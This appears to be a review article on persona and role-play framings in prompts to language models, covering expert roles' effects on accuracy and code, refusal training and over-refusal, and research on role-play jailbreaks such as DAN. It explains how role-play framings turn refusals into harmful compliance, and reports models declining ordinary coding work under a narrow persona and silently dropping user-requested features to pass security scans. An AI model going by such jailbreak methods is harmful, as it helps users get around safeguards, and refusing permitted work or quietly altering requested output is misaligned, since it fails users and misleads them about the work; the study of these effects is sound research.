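# Persona and role-play framings in technical questions to language models, and the safeguards against their misuse

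## Roles, personas and refusals in chat models

A persona prompt tells a language model to answer as a given character or professional, such as a teacher, a lawyer or a senior engineer. It is one kind of role-play framing, which places a request inside a role, a fictional scene, a staged dialogue or a workplace relation. Most people use these framings for ordinary reasons, such as getting an answer at the right level. The framings change the output. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave 162 personas to seven models and asked them questions on subjects from mathematics to personal values. For every model and dataset, the answers varied more across personas than across 30 rewordings of "a helpful assistant", so phrasing alone does not explain the effect.

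Framings also matter for safety. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, in whole or in part. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its developers trained it to refuse, and some of the best-known jailbreaks rely on role-play.

### How a text predictor becomes the Assistant

A large language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text. This stage is called pre-training. Given a sequence of tokens w₁…wₙ, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁…wₙ). To generate text, a program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again.

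This procedure is defined without reference to speakers, but the training text is full of them. To predict the next post in a forum argument, a network has to capture something about the person posting. The word *persona* is used loosely in this literature, but *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) usefully defines it as the set of hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. By this definition, a person who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona.

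A developer can get a predictor to hold a conversation with little more than a short text, placed before the user's first message, that announces a dialogue and describes one of the participants. The most plausible continuation is then whatever that participant would write. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, call this role-play and say it resembles improvised theatre more than a scripted part. They illustrate it with the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object and sticks to it, but a model asked to think of an object does not settle on one and instead produces answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks it to generate the final reveal again, it may name a different object that fits just as well. On this account, the model likewise keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and each new line narrows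 or shifts that range. A long conversation can therefore replace the character that the developer described.

After pre-training, commercial chat models go through post-training, in which developers reward good replies and penalise bad ones. This produces the Assistant persona, the model's default helpful character. According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), post-training selects and refines one of the characters learned in pre-training, and leaves the underlying mechanism for simulating characters in place. Some of the paper's best evidence comes from models that generalised oddly. After researchers trained them to slip insecure code into simple programming tasks, the models expressed a wish to harm people. The effect disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Although the code was much the same in both cases, writing it on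 request suggests an obliging author rather than a malicious one.

Work on model internals also supports the selection account. *Activations* are the lists of numbers that represent a piece of text at one layer of a model, and a *direction* is a line in the space of activations along which a trait can be measured. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that trait directions taken from early in pre-training still steer the finished chat model. The selection account is probably incomplete, though, and Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how much it explains. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes models that picked up arbitrary quirks, such as mentioning bees after an unrelated trigger, from training on third-person stories about human characters. Such a quirk does not obviously belong to any ready-made persona. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) took measurements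 inside three models and conclude in *The Assistant Axis* that post-training "only loosely tethers" the models to the Assistant, their default persona.

### Where a role can enter a conversation

A chat model can get a role from the system prompt, the user's message, or the earlier turns of the conversation, which newcomers tend to overlook. The system prompt is a set of instructions placed before the conversation, usually by the company that deploys the model. A shop might use it to make the model a support agent with a name and a tone of voice.

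By default, a chat model does not remember what it wrote earlier in a conversation, though chat interfaces give the impression that it does. Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Using the Messages API*, explains that the developer's software sends the full conversation history with each request, and that the developer can write earlier assistant messages. This has good uses, such as showing the model a sample reply in the right format. But it also means that an earlier turn in which the Assistant agreed to something does not prove that the model wrote it.

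All this material reaches the model as one sequence of text. Markers separate the system prompt, the user's turns and the Assistant's turns, and post-training teaches the model to give these parts different weight. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes authority levels for instructions, and *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the character that Anthropic intends its model to have. The markers show which part a sentence came from, but not whether it is true. If a user writes "I am the administrator of this server", the model can judge how well the claim fits the rest of the conversation, but verifying it requires something outside the text, such as an account record that the developer has connected.

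### How models learn to refuse

Developers teach refusal largely by example. They collect harmful requests, pair each one with a refusal, and mix these pairs with ordinary requests and ordinary answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the training objective as a weighted sum:

L = α · (loss on harmful requests paired with refusals) + (1 − α) · (loss on benign requests paired with answers)

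The loss measures how far the model's output is from the target response, and α sets how much the refusals count. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which a training mix with only about 5% refusal pairs was often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts.

A harmful request contains much harmless wording, and training teaches the model to associate that wording with refusal. Xue and colleagues call this wording refusal triggers. To test the idea, they removed the harmful intent from each training request and kept the rest, so a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally and securely. They started from a Llama 3 model whose refusals had already been removed, and it refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. With α at 0.2, it still refused 71% of them and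 45% of loose paraphrases that kept only the gist.

Over-refusal means declining a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one. On a benchmark of harmless SQL (database query) questions, safety training that used a generic set of benign examples raised a model's refusal rate from 0.8% to 99.1%. Using benign examples built from the refusal triggers instead reduced the rate to 5.4%, but the success rate of harmful prompts on one test set rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. These are small research models with deliberately crude training, and no commercial assistant refuses 99% of database questions. But if refusal depends partly on wording and setting, a framing that changes the setting can make refusal more or less likely even when the underlying question stays the same.

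Refusals are difficult to count reliably. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares automatic judges with human annotators on replies to harmless requests, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. A judge with strict criteria for compliance scored 0.81, the widely used WildGuard classifier 0.60 and a looser judge 0.48. Refusal rates from studies that use different judges are therefore hard to compare. A low refusal rate also does not show that a model did harm, because a reply can avoid refusing and still be vague, wrong or off topic. Harmful compliance, in which a response gives the harmful help requested, has to be counted separately.

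### The events of 2023 and the competing-objectives account

Much of the vocabulary of this field dates from 2023. Soon after ChatGPT's release, users had begun to trade jailbreaks on social media, and prompts that asked the model to play an unrestricted character, the best known being DAN, spread widely. In May, Shanahan and colleagues published their role-play account. On their view, a model learns from the whole range of human writing and can produce disagreeable characters as readily as pleasant ones, so a jailbreak does not reveal its true voice, because it has none. In July, *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) explained jailbreaks by a conflict between following instructions and staying safe, and later work most often starts from this explanation. Character prompts have since been used to test models. The safety tests in *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly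 released model, include a set called DoAnythingNow, alongside 250 benign queries that check for over-refusal.

Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and stay within safety limits. These aims agree on nearly all requests, but someone can write a prompt that sets them against each other, so that refusing would go against what the rest of training rewarded. Wei and colleagues call this conflict *competing objectives*. It also occurs in harmless requests. If a user asks for a one-word answer on whether it is safe to restart a database, and the honest answer needs a caveat, the model has to give up either the format or the caveat. Role-play can create the same conflict because a request to play a character is itself an instruction, and stepping out of the part to refuse is an unlikely way for the scene to continue.

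Wei and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests from the developers' own safety testing and 317 others. Attacks designed around the explanation succeeded on more than 96% of the requests. In one control, they reversed the instructions that created the conflict and the restricted answers disappeared, which is good evidence that the conflict caused those answers in that case. Other role-play jailbreaks may succeed for a different reason. Wei and colleagues also describe *mismatched generalisation*, in which safety training covers fewer kinds of text than pre-training did. An unusual fictional setting might get past a model because its safety examples contained nothing similar. The two causes are difficult to tell apart from the outside. The models are also more than three years old, and the scoring recorded whether answers were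 on topic but not whether they were accurate.

Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not remove the conflict, because it comes from what training rewards. That part of their argument has held up well, and OpenAI later changed the reward.

### Dual-use requests

A dual-use request asks for information that can serve both legitimate and harmful work. Technical questions are often dual-use. Knowing how a web service behaves under heavy load helps its owner add capacity, but could also help an attacker take it offline. Both may word the request identically, so a model that sorts requests into safe and unsafe has to rely mostly on the user's stated purpose.

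Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show that refusal training can make a model too sensitive to a prompt's wording. OpenAI's o3 fully answered one dual-use question but refused another that asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words. Their method, which OpenAI used in GPT-5, judges the model's output. Each response gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, r = h · s. A very helpful answer that clearly breaks policy gets a reward of 0.9 × 0 = 0, while a general answer that stays within policy might get 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a restricted answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. In a controlled comparison, this method produced safer responses to dual-use prompts than refusal training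 did, and similarly safe responses to openly malicious ones.

In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 115 tasks, each written in benign, dual-use and malicious versions. They scored each response from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and gave unsafe responses zero. GPT-5.4 had the highest average across the three versions, at 0.56, while the average for all models was 0.42. Some of the shortfall from a perfect score is unavoidable, since a malicious request leaves little room for safe help. Models stayed safe across all three versions of a task less often when the user wanted an explanation or help with troubleshooting than when the user asked for a plan. This is a problem for technical work, because explanation and troubleshooting make up much of what engineers ask for. Keeping an answer general did not reliably make it safe. Models did better when they recast the request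 as a safer task and answered that one concretely.

### Four kinds of framing

A user might ask a plain question such as "Our web service takes four seconds to load a page at midday. What should we check first?" Each framing below leaves the technical problem unchanged.

| Framing | The same question in that framing |
|---|---|
| A role given to the model | "You are a senior reliability engineer. Our web service takes four seconds to load a page at midday. What should we check first?" |
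| A fictional scene | "Write a scene in which Mara, an engineer at an online bookshop, works out why its web service takes four seconds to load a page at midday." |
| A staged dialogue | "Here is a chat between two engineers whose web service takes four seconds to load a page at midday. They have ruled out the network. Write the next message." |
| A claim about the user or the working relation | "I run operations here and you report to me. Our web service takes four seconds to load a page at midday. What should we check first?" |

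Researchers already draw parts of this division. Tseng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs*, separate work that assigns a persona to the model from work that adapts the model to its user's persona. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023) similarly separates prompts that state who the model is from prompts that state who the audience is. Its 162 roles include 50 interpersonal roles, some from the workplace.

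Some evidence suggests that models process assigned roles and fictional characters differently, though both involve pretending. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) broke the activations of a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, into features, which are recurring components that often match a recognisable concept. They compared the model answering as itself (the default), answering as one of four assigned personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and writing a story. At the latest layer they examined, the default setting shared 24 features with the persona setting and 4 with the story setting. This suggests that a persona is the Assistant with something added, while a story character is mostly something else. The key findings also held in a Llama model. However, the test messages were emotional remarks, so the figures may not carry over to technical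 questions.

A fictional scene has a narrator who stands outside the characters, whereas a staged dialogue gives the model the next line to fill, with the earlier lines as precedent. Real prompts mix these framings. For example, a company's system prompt may name the model, describe the customer and include a sample exchange in one paragraph. Developers cannot simply train away the capacity for role-play, because many users want it. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026) surveys systems built for role-play, including Character-LLM, which made it part of the training objective.

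## What an expert role does to technical answers

The most common advice about persona prompts is to start with an expert role, such as "You are a senior engineer". Some of this advice comes from the companies that build the models. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) cites a Google guide that tells users to assign a role, and sample prompts from Anthropic and OpenAI that address the model as an expert tax analyst and a world-class Python developer.

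Giving a language model an expert role could plausibly make its answers more accurate, because the model continues text, and text by experts is right more often than text by beginners. But experts also write more densely, use more specialist terms and assume their readers know more, so a role could change the style of an answer without changing its substance. The role adds no facts to the prompt, and post-training has already rewarded the Assistant persona for correct answers.

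It therefore helps to measure four outcomes separately: correctness, depth, vocabulary, and the assumptions an answer makes about its reader. An answer is correct if its claims are true or its code passes its tests, and deep if it deals with trade-offs, unusual cases and priorities. Users may well assume that a long answer full of specialist terms is more accurate, but the evidence for that is poor.

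### Correctness on questions with fixed answers

Researchers usually test correctness with questions that have one right answer. In an early study, *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues tested 162 roles on factual questions. They found no reliable benefit, and the effects were small and hard to predict. The models they used were much weaker than later ones, so the test was worth repeating.

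Basil and colleagues repeated the experiment on six commercial models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry from GPQA Diamond, and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, which gives ten options per question. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, they asked each question 25 times under each prompt.

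On GPQA Diamond, no expert role reliably improved any model, even when the expertise matched the subject of the question. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert role, but Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 8.9 percentage points higher as an engineering expert (confidence interval 3.3 to 14.8). Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, showed no such gain. The only significant improvement on GPQA Diamond came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer as a young child, which is probably a quirk of that model. The researchers kept the benchmark's usual system prompt, which already calls the model "a very intelligent assistant", so the comparison doesn't show what an expert role does without that praise.

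Roles that implied ignorance had clearer effects. o4-mini did worse as a layperson, a young child and a toddler, and GPT-4o did worse as a toddler. This asymmetry makes sense because a role can keep a model from using its knowledge but cannot add to that knowledge.

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that expert roles lowered accuracy on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They wrote each role at three lengths. Accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest role and 66.3% with the longest. They also built PRISM, a system meant to keep the benefits of a role without losing accuracy. The table gives MMLU accuracy for five small models with their default prompt, with an expert role matched to the subject, and with PRISM.

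| Model | Default prompt | Matched expert role | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 71.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 68.4% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 52.7% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 52.6% |

The two largest drops should be read with some caution. On social science questions, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. At least part of that drop probably occurred because the model formatted its answers in a way that the scoring could not match to an option. Hu and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that a role pushes a model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. In one of their examples, Mistral-7B was asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3. It correctly answered 35/36 without a role, but miscounted the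 outcomes when given the role of a mathematics expert.

PRISM has a model write answers with and without an expert role, then judge each pair twice, with the order swapped. It keeps the role's answer only if that answer wins both times. PRISM uses the kept answers to train a small add-on to the model, and trains a gate to control when the add-on is active. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gate activated the add-on for only about 6% of MMLU questions. Accuracy stayed at 71.7%, while the model's average score on a set of open questions rose from 7.56 to 7.76 out of 10. Using the matched expert role every time gave 7.53. The gain is small, but it fits the idea that an expert role helps with some requests and harms others.

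Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, reached a milder verdict. They tested nine open-weight models, with between 2 and 72 billion parameters, on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Unusually, they first set out what a role ought to do. If M(p, T) is a model's accuracy on task T with persona p, and ∅ stands for no persona, then the advantage of the persona is:

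Adv(p, T) = M(p, T) − M(∅, T)

An expert role in the right subject should not make answers worse. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, the role improved performance or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of tasks. Llama-3.1-70B improved on 37% of tasks when it played an expert in a focused field, such as ancient history rather than history. With very narrow expert roles, Gemma-2-27B got worse on 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved on. In some subjects, including engineering and physics, expert roles either made no difference or made performance worse, fairly consistently across models.

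Irrelevant details did more damage. A persona's name or favourite colour should make no difference to a mathematics answer, so its advantage should be zero. Luz de Araujo and colleagues took the worst result among twelve names or six colours:

Rob(T) = min Adv(p, T), over the irrelevant personas p

With the worst-scoring irrelevant detail added to the role, accuracy changed significantly in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of detail, and fell by almost 30 percentage points in the worst cases. Because this measure uses the lowest score, it partly reflects chance, and 30 points is an extreme drop rather than a typical one. But irrelevant details also lowered accuracy on average, and larger models were no more robust to them. Telling a model that such details should not affect its answer helped only the largest models. Anyone who uses a role should probably leave out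 the invented name and biography.

### Depth and clarity in open answers

Engineers rarely ask multiple-choice questions. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) put 1,140 open questions to GPT-4o mini, covering 38 expert roles in six domains, including technology. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities without being told which prompt had produced it.

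A one-line expert role raised the depth score from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered the clarity score from 4.90 to 4.72. Accuracy was 4.05 with and without the role. More detailed roles, which the researchers picked to suit each question, raised depth to 3.92 but lowered clarity to 4.55 and accuracy to about 4.01. The average over all six qualities hardly changed because the gains and losses offset each other.

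Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the question. When people wanted advice, answers with a detailed role scored slightly higher than answers without a role, at 4.40 against 4.38. When they wanted an explanation, such as the difference between monolithic and microservice architectures (one large program or many small ones), answers without a role scored highest, at 4.44 against 4.33 for the one-line expert role. Answers without a role also scored highest across all the technology questions. The questions were synthetic, though, and the differences are small.

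In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) took real conversations in which users had assigned the model a role and wrote a version of each request without it. They ran both versions on eight models and continued each conversation for three to five turns with a simulated user. Roles raised depth scores by 18 to 20 percentage points of the scoring scale in four Qwen models, by 10.5 in Gemini 3 Flash and by 7.7 in GPT-5.4, but did not change them in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gains remained after the researchers allowed for the greater length of the answers, and human annotators agreed well with the automatic depth scores.

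In one pair of prompts, the user asked for a way to predict sepsis in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries, and the only difference was the phrase "as a data scientist". The model described a generic prediction pipeline without the phrase. When it was added, the model addressed the shortage of positive cases in the data and noted that the two injuries call for different treatment, and the depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2. This change in substance is the best argument for using a role.

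The same role made every model worse at following exact instructions, such as a word limit or a forbidden word. The share of answers that met all such constraints fell by 17 to 30 percentage points. A program checked the answers, so neither a judge's taste nor the length of the answers can explain the drop. This may be the most harmful side effect for technical work, since another program often has to read the output.

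Answers with a role also tended to include more specifics that nothing in the conversation supported. This effect disappeared after adjusting for length, so the likely cause is that longer answers make more claims. Ji and colleagues examined 321 cases of unsupported specifics from the largest Qwen model, about 7% of its answers with a role. A third were statistics and a quarter were named people, products or institutions. The researchers did not look the claims up, and some may be true. Readers still have to check them, and an expert tone makes that easier to forget.

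### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the form of the question. Open answers leave room for depth, which a single-letter answer to a multiple-choice question does not. Hu and colleagues tested expert roles on MT-Bench, a set of open questions that a judge model scores from 1 to 10. The roles raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information from a text and by 0.60 for science and engineering, but lowered scores for coding by 0.65.

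Scores for open answers also depend on the judge. Hu and colleagues themselves say that the science role gave the model no new facts and steered it towards the structured format that the judge expected. Ji and colleagues had Gemini, GPT and Claude models rescore 200 pairs of answers. The gain in depth held with all three, but the effect on correctness was positive or negative depending on the judge. Claims that a role makes open answers more accurate are therefore weak unless they rest on tests or on fact-checking by experts.

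The effect of model size depends partly on the kind of role. The heavy losses on MMLU occurred in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, while the larger commercial models that Basil and colleagues tested mostly showed no change. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that larger models gained more from expert roles written for each question, but not from a fixed role for the whole subject.

Training seems to matter too. The two R1 models in the table were trained on another model's step-by-step solutions. Almost any persona, whatever its field, improved their scores on open questions about reasoning, coding and science. R1-Llama-8B's coding score rose from 5.70 to 6.13 with an average persona and to 6.30 with the coding expert. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the longer prompt.

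Studies use the word "role" for prompts that differ widely in length and specificity. Hu and colleagues found that long role descriptions lowered MMLU scores more than short ones did, but improved answers to open questions more. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that each step toward a narrower speciality added about 0.8 percentage points of accuracy. "You are a senior engineer" is both short and broad, so it should have little effect, good or bad.

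### Developer roles in code and code security

Correctness is easier to test in code than in prose because researchers can run the code. *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on 221 programming tasks with every combination of five prompting techniques. Giving the models the role of a software developer who follows best practices made their code slightly cleaner but slightly less likely to be correct. Correctness improved when the prompt included either the function's signature (the line that names it and its inputs) or two examples of inputs with the right outputs. Both supply details about the task that the model would otherwise have to guess.

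In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and registered their hypotheses before collecting data. Each role was a biography several paragraphs long. One described a senior engineer who likes structure, another an engineer who prefers to write as little as possible, and a third a research librarian. Each model did 12 tasks five times under each role. The table shows the share of tests passed and the change in response length.

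| Role | Opus 4.8: tests passed | Opus 4.8: length | GPT-5.5: tests passed | GPT-5.5: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2% | – | 96.8% | – |
| Structured engineer | 86.9% | +16% | 95.7% | −3% |
| Minimalist engineer | 89.7% | −30% | 96.0% | −25% |
| Research librarian | 67.1% | −20% | 94.5% | −9% |

Neither engineer role made the code more correct, and the small drops could be due to chance. The test could hardly have shown an improvement, since both models passed nearly everything without a role. The code's style did change, but the minimalist's biography mentions that his code is usually shorter than his teammates', which a model could take as an instruction to write shorter code.

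The librarian had the largest effect. Opus 4.8 opened most of its answers by pointing out that it was not a programmer, and in 12 of 60 cases it wrote no code, although nothing in the biography told it to decline. Basil and colleagues saw something similar when they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an expert role in the wrong field. On average, it declined to answer in about 10 of 25 attempts per question, usually saying that it lacked the expertise. Companies risk such refusals, which have nothing to do with safety, when their system prompt gives a model a narrow job and customers ask about something else.

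Security is a natural place to try a role, because a model may know how to write safer code than it produces by default. Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *WildCode Revisited*, took 1,126 real requests for code and sent them to five models, with and without an instruction to act as a security researcher. A static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it, then looked for flaws. The researchers weighted each flaw by severity (5 for high, 3 for medium and 1 for low) and took the average:

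score = (sum of the weights) / (number of flaws)

The security role did not reliably lower this score, and one model reached 2.09 with it, among the highest values in the study. For most models, the prompt that worked best listed the flaws the analyser had already found, and it brought two models down to about 1.6. But a lower score does not prove that the code is safer, because the score is the average severity of the flaws. Code with one severe flaw scores 5, and the same code with four minor flaws added scores (5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 1.8.

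In *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*, Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues (2026) began every prompt with "senior software engineer" and varied the instructions that followed, so their results don't show what the role does by itself. Adding security guidance for GPT-4o cut high-severity findings from 20.8% to 13.6%, while low-severity findings rose from 32% to 43.5%. Stricter prompts also sometimes led the models to silently remove or rewrite something the user had explicitly asked for. Such changes would improve the scanner results, but the program may no longer work as intended.

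Precise requirements seem more useful than a general appeal to expertise. According to *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026), asking for "secure code" only sometimes helps, and developers get better results by naming the exact measure, such as hashing passwords with a salt (random data that makes stolen passwords harder to recover).

### Vocabulary and assumptions about the reader

Users notice changes in vocabulary first, but researchers have measured this outcome the least. Xiao and colleagues read the answers in their study and found that roles brought in more specialist terms and more caveats, which would explain the lower clarity scores. Ji and colleagues scored how well the tone suited the role, but they treat those scores as description only because their human annotators and the automatic judge agreed poorly.

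The right vocabulary depends on who is reading. According to *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), novices need short, plain answers that explain the basic concepts, while experts want the conclusion first, in the terms of their field and without the basics. The prompt "You are a senior engineer" describes the writer but doesn't specify the reader. Senior engineers often write for each other, so a model may well assume the reader is one too.

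Models already tend to answer above the user's level of expertise. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) compares each user's apparent expertise with the level of the answer in 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. The answer was above the user's level in 57.4% of conversations and below it in only 4.2%. An expert role seems more likely to widen that gap than to close it.

Describing the reader, the obvious remedy, can have side effects. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,055 programming problems and told them they were helping a developer of a certain nationality, gender and experience, details that had no bearing on the problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 67.6% with a neutral prompt and 0.2 to 3.6 percentage points fewer with each of the 18 descriptions, although only one of these differences was statistically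 significant after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-OSS-120B solved 3.4 to 5.7 points more with the descriptions, but this result is less certain because the researchers had to drop about a fifth of the model's answers, mostly on hard problems.

Gemini also referred to the developer's experience, in its answer or its reasoning, in 53% of cases. Gupta and colleagues deliberately chose the wording that produced the most such references, so everyday prompts probably have weaker effects. Still, it seems wiser to tell a model what the reader knows about the subject ("I write Python but have never looked into memory problems") than who the reader is.

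### Illustration: a memory leak with and without the role

A memory leak is a fault in which a program keeps memory that it no longer needs. Suppose someone asks: "Our Python web service uses more memory every hour until it crashes. Why?" The two answers below are an illustration and not the output of a model. The first has no role:

> The program is probably keeping data it no longer needs. A common cause is a list or cache that gains an entry with every request and never loses one. You could record which kinds of object use the most memory now and again in an hour, then look at whatever has grown.

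The second follows "You are a senior engineer":

> This looks like unbounded object retention. The usual causes are a module-level cache with no eviction policy or callbacks that outlive the request. I would take heap snapshots an hour apart under steady load, diff them by type, and trace the retainers of whatever has grown.

Both answers give the same main diagnosis. "Unbounded object retention" means holding on to more and more data, and an eviction policy is a rule for removing old entries from a cache. The second answer has more depth, because it names another possible cause, has the user keep the load steady so that the two measurements are comparable, and adds a step for finding out what keeps the objects alive. But the user has to know how to take a heap snapshot, a record of the objects in memory. The user could have got this depth in plain words by asking for several possible causes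 and a way to tell them apart.

If the leak is actually in a library written in C, which reserves memory that Python does not track, a user who follows either answer will look for growing Python objects and find none. Giving the engineer a grander title would not help, because nothing in the prompt points to the library. If the user adds a measurement showing that the service's total memory grows by 200 MB an hour while its Python objects stay the same size, a model can infer that the leak is probably in code outside Python, with or without the role. To check a proposed fix, the user can run the service under the same load for a few hours and see whether its memory use levels off.

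## Fictional scenes and staged dialogues

An expert role mostly changes how a model answers, but fictional scenes and staged dialogues can also change whether it answers, so most research on them concerns refusals. A single anecdote is weak evidence that the fictional setting made the difference. Someone who rewrites a refused question as a scene from a novel and then gets an answer has usually changed the wording and level of detail too, and the original question might have worked on a second try.

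### Isolating the effect of a framing

To isolate the framing, researchers send the same request twice, once on its own and once inside the framing, with its wording unchanged. If refusals fall, the framing may have weakened the model's resistance to harmful requests in particular, or it may have changed how the model handles every request. To tell these apart, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful request. The counterpart keeps the topic, the grammatical form and the output format, but drops the harmful goal. Each pair yields four prompts:

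| | On its own | Inside the framing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Does the model refuse in the first place? | Does the refusal survive? |
| Harmless counterpart | Does the model already over-refuse? | Does the model still give a useful answer? |

A framing can only remove a refusal that exists. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore set aside the requests that a model answered even without a framing when they compared lost refusals with surviving ones. With R = 1 for a refusal and R = 0 for any other response, they sorted the rest into two groups:

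reversed: R(plain) = 1 and R(framed) = 0

retained: R(plain) = 1 and R(framed) = 1

When a fictional framing turns refusals into answers, some of those answers are harmful and others are useless. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests in plain form and gives harmful help on 15. Inside a story, it refuses 10, gives harmful help on 45, and responds to the other 45 with vague, wrong or useless text. Refusals fall by 70 percentage points, but harmful answers rise by only 30.

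The method also depends on the counterparts being harmless and well matched. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, without independent validation, and later found two faulty ones, one still harmful and the other garbled. Leaving both out of the final comparisons changed no result by more than 0.81 points.

### Role-play and refusal in four open models

Chowdhury and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B on 920 harmful requests from two public benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench. They wrote four role-play framings that drew on known jailbreaks. Depending on the model and the benchmark, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain requests, but only between 0% and 10.4% of the same requests inside the role-play, averaged over the four framings.

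The researchers report a flaw in the comparison. For the Llama and Qwen models, the plain requests came with a system message telling the model it was a helpful assistant, but the framed requests did not. The drop in refusals could therefore reflect both changes, and the researchers did not estimate their effects separately. Gemma's format has no place for a system message, so its comparison avoids this problem, and its refusals also fell sharply. The system message was a single generic sentence, so it probably explains little of the large drop in the other three models, but their exact figures should not be attributed to role-play alone.

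A second experiment avoided this problem by treating the system message the same way throughout. The researchers divided each framing into a persona and two other parts, then tested all eight combinations on 457 pairs of requests. Without the persona, harmful compliance rose by 38.4 points on average when the first of the other two parts was added to the second, and by 53.7 when the second was added to the first. Adding the persona to both raised it by another 12.4 points. This increase may look small partly because harmful compliance was already high by then. Still, the result counts against the common idea that these jailbreaks work mainly because the model takes on a character. Because the parts acted together, testing each one on its own could miss much of its effect.

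These attacks were written to overcome refusals, so the results do not show how often an ordinary request for a short story leads a model to give harmful help. Measurements suggest that the models' activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones under role-play. But the models are small, with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters, and larger models with newer safety training may respond differently.

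### Results for frontier models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports tests on single harmful and benign requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, the model refused none of the benign requests and avoided giving harmful help on 94.67% of the harmful ones, compared with 97.09% for its predecessor, Mythos 5. With the system prompt that Anthropic uses in its chat service, the model refused 0.34% of the benign requests and avoided giving harmful help on 99.53% of the harmful ones.

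Some of the failures would not show up in a count of refusals, because the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail, often while discouraging the activity. Anthropic deliberately graded strictly and marked many such responses as harmful.

Anthropic's percentages do not isolate the effect of fiction or role-play. According to the system card, policy experts who read the transcripts found the model somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that could make a harmful request look legitimate. For example, it was slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. Anthropic had noticed a similar weakness to fiction and role-play in Claude Opus 5, although its July 2026 summary for that model reports high rates of harmless responses and few over-refusals. The experts did not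 find the weakness in the newer model pervasive, and the chat service's system prompt partly reduced it. The tests left out safeguards that Anthropic adds in production, such as real-time probes. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a later upgrade to the model, so these results concern the previous version.

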